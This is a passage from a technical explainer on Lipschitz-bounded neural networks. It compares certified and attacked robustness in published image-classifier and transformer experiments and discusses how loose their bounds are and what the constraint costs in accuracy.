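Researchers often test at distances of 36/255 (0.14) and 72/255 (0.28), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies the image above at 0.14 but not at 0.28. If an attack fails at 0.28, the image counts towards attacked accuracy but not certified accuracy. This could happen for several reasons.

The Lipschitz bound of 1 may be loose. If the true constant were 0.8, the radius certified with it would be 0.30, enough to cover the distance. The constant may instead be 1, but only at inputs far from this image, with a local constant of 0.8 nearby. The factor $\sqrt2$ may also be too pessimistic for these two classes, because it assumes that their scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Finally, the attack may have missed a harmful change of length 0.26. Only the first explanation concerns the gap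 ratio of the global bound.

The difference between certified and attacked accuracy also depends on the distance chosen. At distance zero both equal the ordinary test accuracy, however loose the bound is, and at a very large distance both fall to zero.

Attacks contain more information than these accuracies. Suppose that an attack changes the answer with a change of length $d$. The margin then falls from at least $M$ to at most zero over that distance, so the true Lipschitz constant $L_{\text{true}}$ is at least $M/(\sqrt2\,d)$. Dividing the certified bound by this value gives

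$$\frac{L}{L_{\text{true}}}\le\frac{d}{r} .$$

If an attack changed the answer of the 1-Lipschitz network at a distance of 0.30, its certificate would be at most 25 percent too high. The smallest value of $d/r$ over a test set is therefore both a gap ratio and an upper limit on the certificate's slack. An accuracy table records only whether $d$ and $r$ exceed a fixed distance, so it does not give their ratio.

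Some networks are designed to bring this ratio close to 1 for every image. In a two-class network whose single score has a gradient of length exactly 1, the score near the decision boundary equals the distance to it. Brau and colleagues call such networks signed distance classifiers. A Lipschitz bound of 1 is not enough to give a network this property, because the gradient may be shorter than 1 around most images.

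### Certified and attacked accuracy in published tests

Wang and Manchester report certified and attacked accuracy for Sandwich networks, but they measured the two on different networks. They ran the attacks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attack methods.

| Dataset | Accuracy reported | Parameters | No change | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Certified | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
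| CIFAR-100 | Attacked | 12 million | 56.5% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 31.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Certified | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Attacked | 37 million | 35.0% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 21.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the certified and attacked accuracies differ by 11.8 points at 36/255, but the networks also differ by 10.2 points on unchanged images, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with the certificate. The Tiny-ImageNet networks are much more alike in size and in accuracy on unchanged images. Their certified and attacked accuracies differ by 5.2 points at the smallest distance and 8.0 points at the largest. The two CIFAR-10 accuracies of Leino and colleagues in the previous section differ by 10.8 points, and both come from a single network.

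The highest accuracies depend heavily on extra data. Brau and colleagues report that the best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74 percent, from a network trained on 300 million images generated by another model. That network was trained adversarially and has no certificate, so its 26-point shortfall from perfect accuracy does not measure how loose a certified bound is. Generated images help certified networks too. In the studies that Brau and colleagues cite, they added up to 8 percent to certified accuracy, and doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percent. Designers are also increasing model size. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, scales to billions of parameters. It keeps its matrices orthogonal by moving each update along the set of orthogonal matrices, and it replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, which cannot change a vector's length.

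Comparing a network's certified and attacked accuracy can also reveal a false certificate, because attacked accuracy can never be lower than a correct certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-authors formally checked the published code for Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks and found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although harmful changes within that distance existed for some of the certified images. Power iteration can also cause errors because it underestimates a matrix's norm. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so its result is safe to use in a certificate.

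### Transformers with enforced bounds

Standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so a transformer must be modified before a global bound can be certified. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) replaces each residual connection $x+g(x)$ with a weighted average of $x$ and $g(x)$, which has Lipschitz bound 1 whenever $g$ does. It also divides the attention scores by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, removes layer normalization, and limits the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. The norm used in its bounds is the largest root-mean-square size of any token's vector.

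The certificate takes two steps. The first bounds how large the activations can become at each layer, because the sensitivity of attention depends on the size of its inputs. The second works through the layers. If the bound so far is $L$ and a block has constant $c$, the bound after the residual connection is $(1-\alpha)L+\alpha Lc$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the block. (For a block without attention, the printed formula divides by the steepest slope of the activation function twice, which makes the bound slightly too small. The error is at most 13 percent per block.)

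Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text. They also tested the earlier LipsFormer design. The table gives the largest single activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Network | Limit on weight norms | Certified bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | none enforced | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
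| Hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| Standard baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Spectral normalization rescales a whole matrix to meet its limit, while the caps reduce only the singular values above that limit. The network with a bound of $10^{264}$ also trained on four times as many tokens as the others.

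Most of that bound appears to come from attention. If the network has 12 blocks, like the smallest GPT-2, then $\alpha=1/24$. With each weight norm limited to 16, the layers without attention can multiply the bound by at most about 12 each, or $10^{13}$ in total. Attention would account for the remaining 250 orders of magnitude, because its certificate allows for activations that grow from layer to layer, although those in the test batch stayed below 160.

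Newhouse and colleagues take these small activations as a sign that their bounds may be loose. This is reasonable, but small activations do not provide a lower bound on sensitivity. For example, $\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. Computing a gap ratio would require the Jacobian norm at some input, in the same norm as the certificate. The table contains further evidence that the bounds give little information about the functions. The networks with bounds of $10^{110}$ and $10^{134}$ differ in accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the one with the smaller bound is more accurate.

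On the easier task of modelling Shakespeare's text, a transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger unconstrained model, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the larger model may not have been carefully tuned. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

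### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

Louis Béthune and co-authors argued in 2022 that any classifier with Lipschitz constant $L$ becomes 1-Lipschitz when its scores are divided by $L$. The division keeps the scores in the same order, so the classifier's answers don't change. Requiring a bound of 1 therefore does not lower the best accuracy a classifier can reach. By this argument, even the transformer with a bound of $10^{264}$ has a 1-Lipschitz version with the same 39.5 percent accuracy. That version would certify nothing useful, because its margins would shrink by the same factor of $10^{264}$. Requiring margins that are large relative to the bound, however, may lower accuracy.

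The usual training loss pushes for large margins even when nobody intends it. Suppose that a classifier scores the correct class 0.34 above nine others, which are tied. Its answer is right, but its cross-entropy is 2.00, barely better than the 2.30 of a uniform guess. Dividing all the scores by a *temperature* of 0.05 before computing the loss lowers it to 0.01. A high temperature therefore keeps the loss pushing for larger margins on images that the network already classifies correctly, while a low one concentrates it on the mistakes. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large distances but reduce ordinary accuracy. Lai and colleagues designed their logit annealing loss to push less on images whose margins are already large, so that training can focus on the rest.

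Tests at several bounds suggest that a Lipschitz bound need not reduce accuracy. Wang and Manchester trained networks on CIFAR-10 with bounds of 1, 10 and 100. With a suitable bound, networks built from each layer type except AOL classified unchanged images more accurately than an unconstrained convolutional network did. Accuracy fell when the bound was too small, but the smallest bounds worked best against large attacks, again except with AOL. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small fully connected networks with certified bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Both reached only about 45 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

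The layer type can still limit accuracy, because some designs exclude functions whose true Lipschitz constant meets the bound. Among ReLU networks on CIFAR-100, an AOL network with 48 million parameters reached 31.6 percent accuracy on unchanged images, an orthogonal network of the same size reached 52.2 percent, and a Sandwich network with 3 million parameters reached 54.2 percent. The theorem of Anil and colleagues explains part of the shortfall of the first two, since slack between layers uses up part of the permitted slope. A tighter certificate therefore reduces both the accuracy lost to the constraint and the gap ratio.

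Model size matters less in these tests. Increasing the Sandwich network from 3 to 48 million parameters raised its accuracy on unchanged images by 3.3 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.0 percent of the images at 36/255, compared with 19.5 percent for one with 167 million parameters. A Sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7 percent.

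The drop from 39.5 to 21.2 percent in the transformers is harder to explain. The limits on weight norms changed what the layers could compute, the more accurate network was trained on four times as much text, and Newhouse and colleagues chose the scale of the final scores by trial. They suggest that adjusting the temperature during training might help. Repeating the run with a bound of 10 at several temperatures and with equal amounts of text would test how much of the drop comes from the constraint on the layers.
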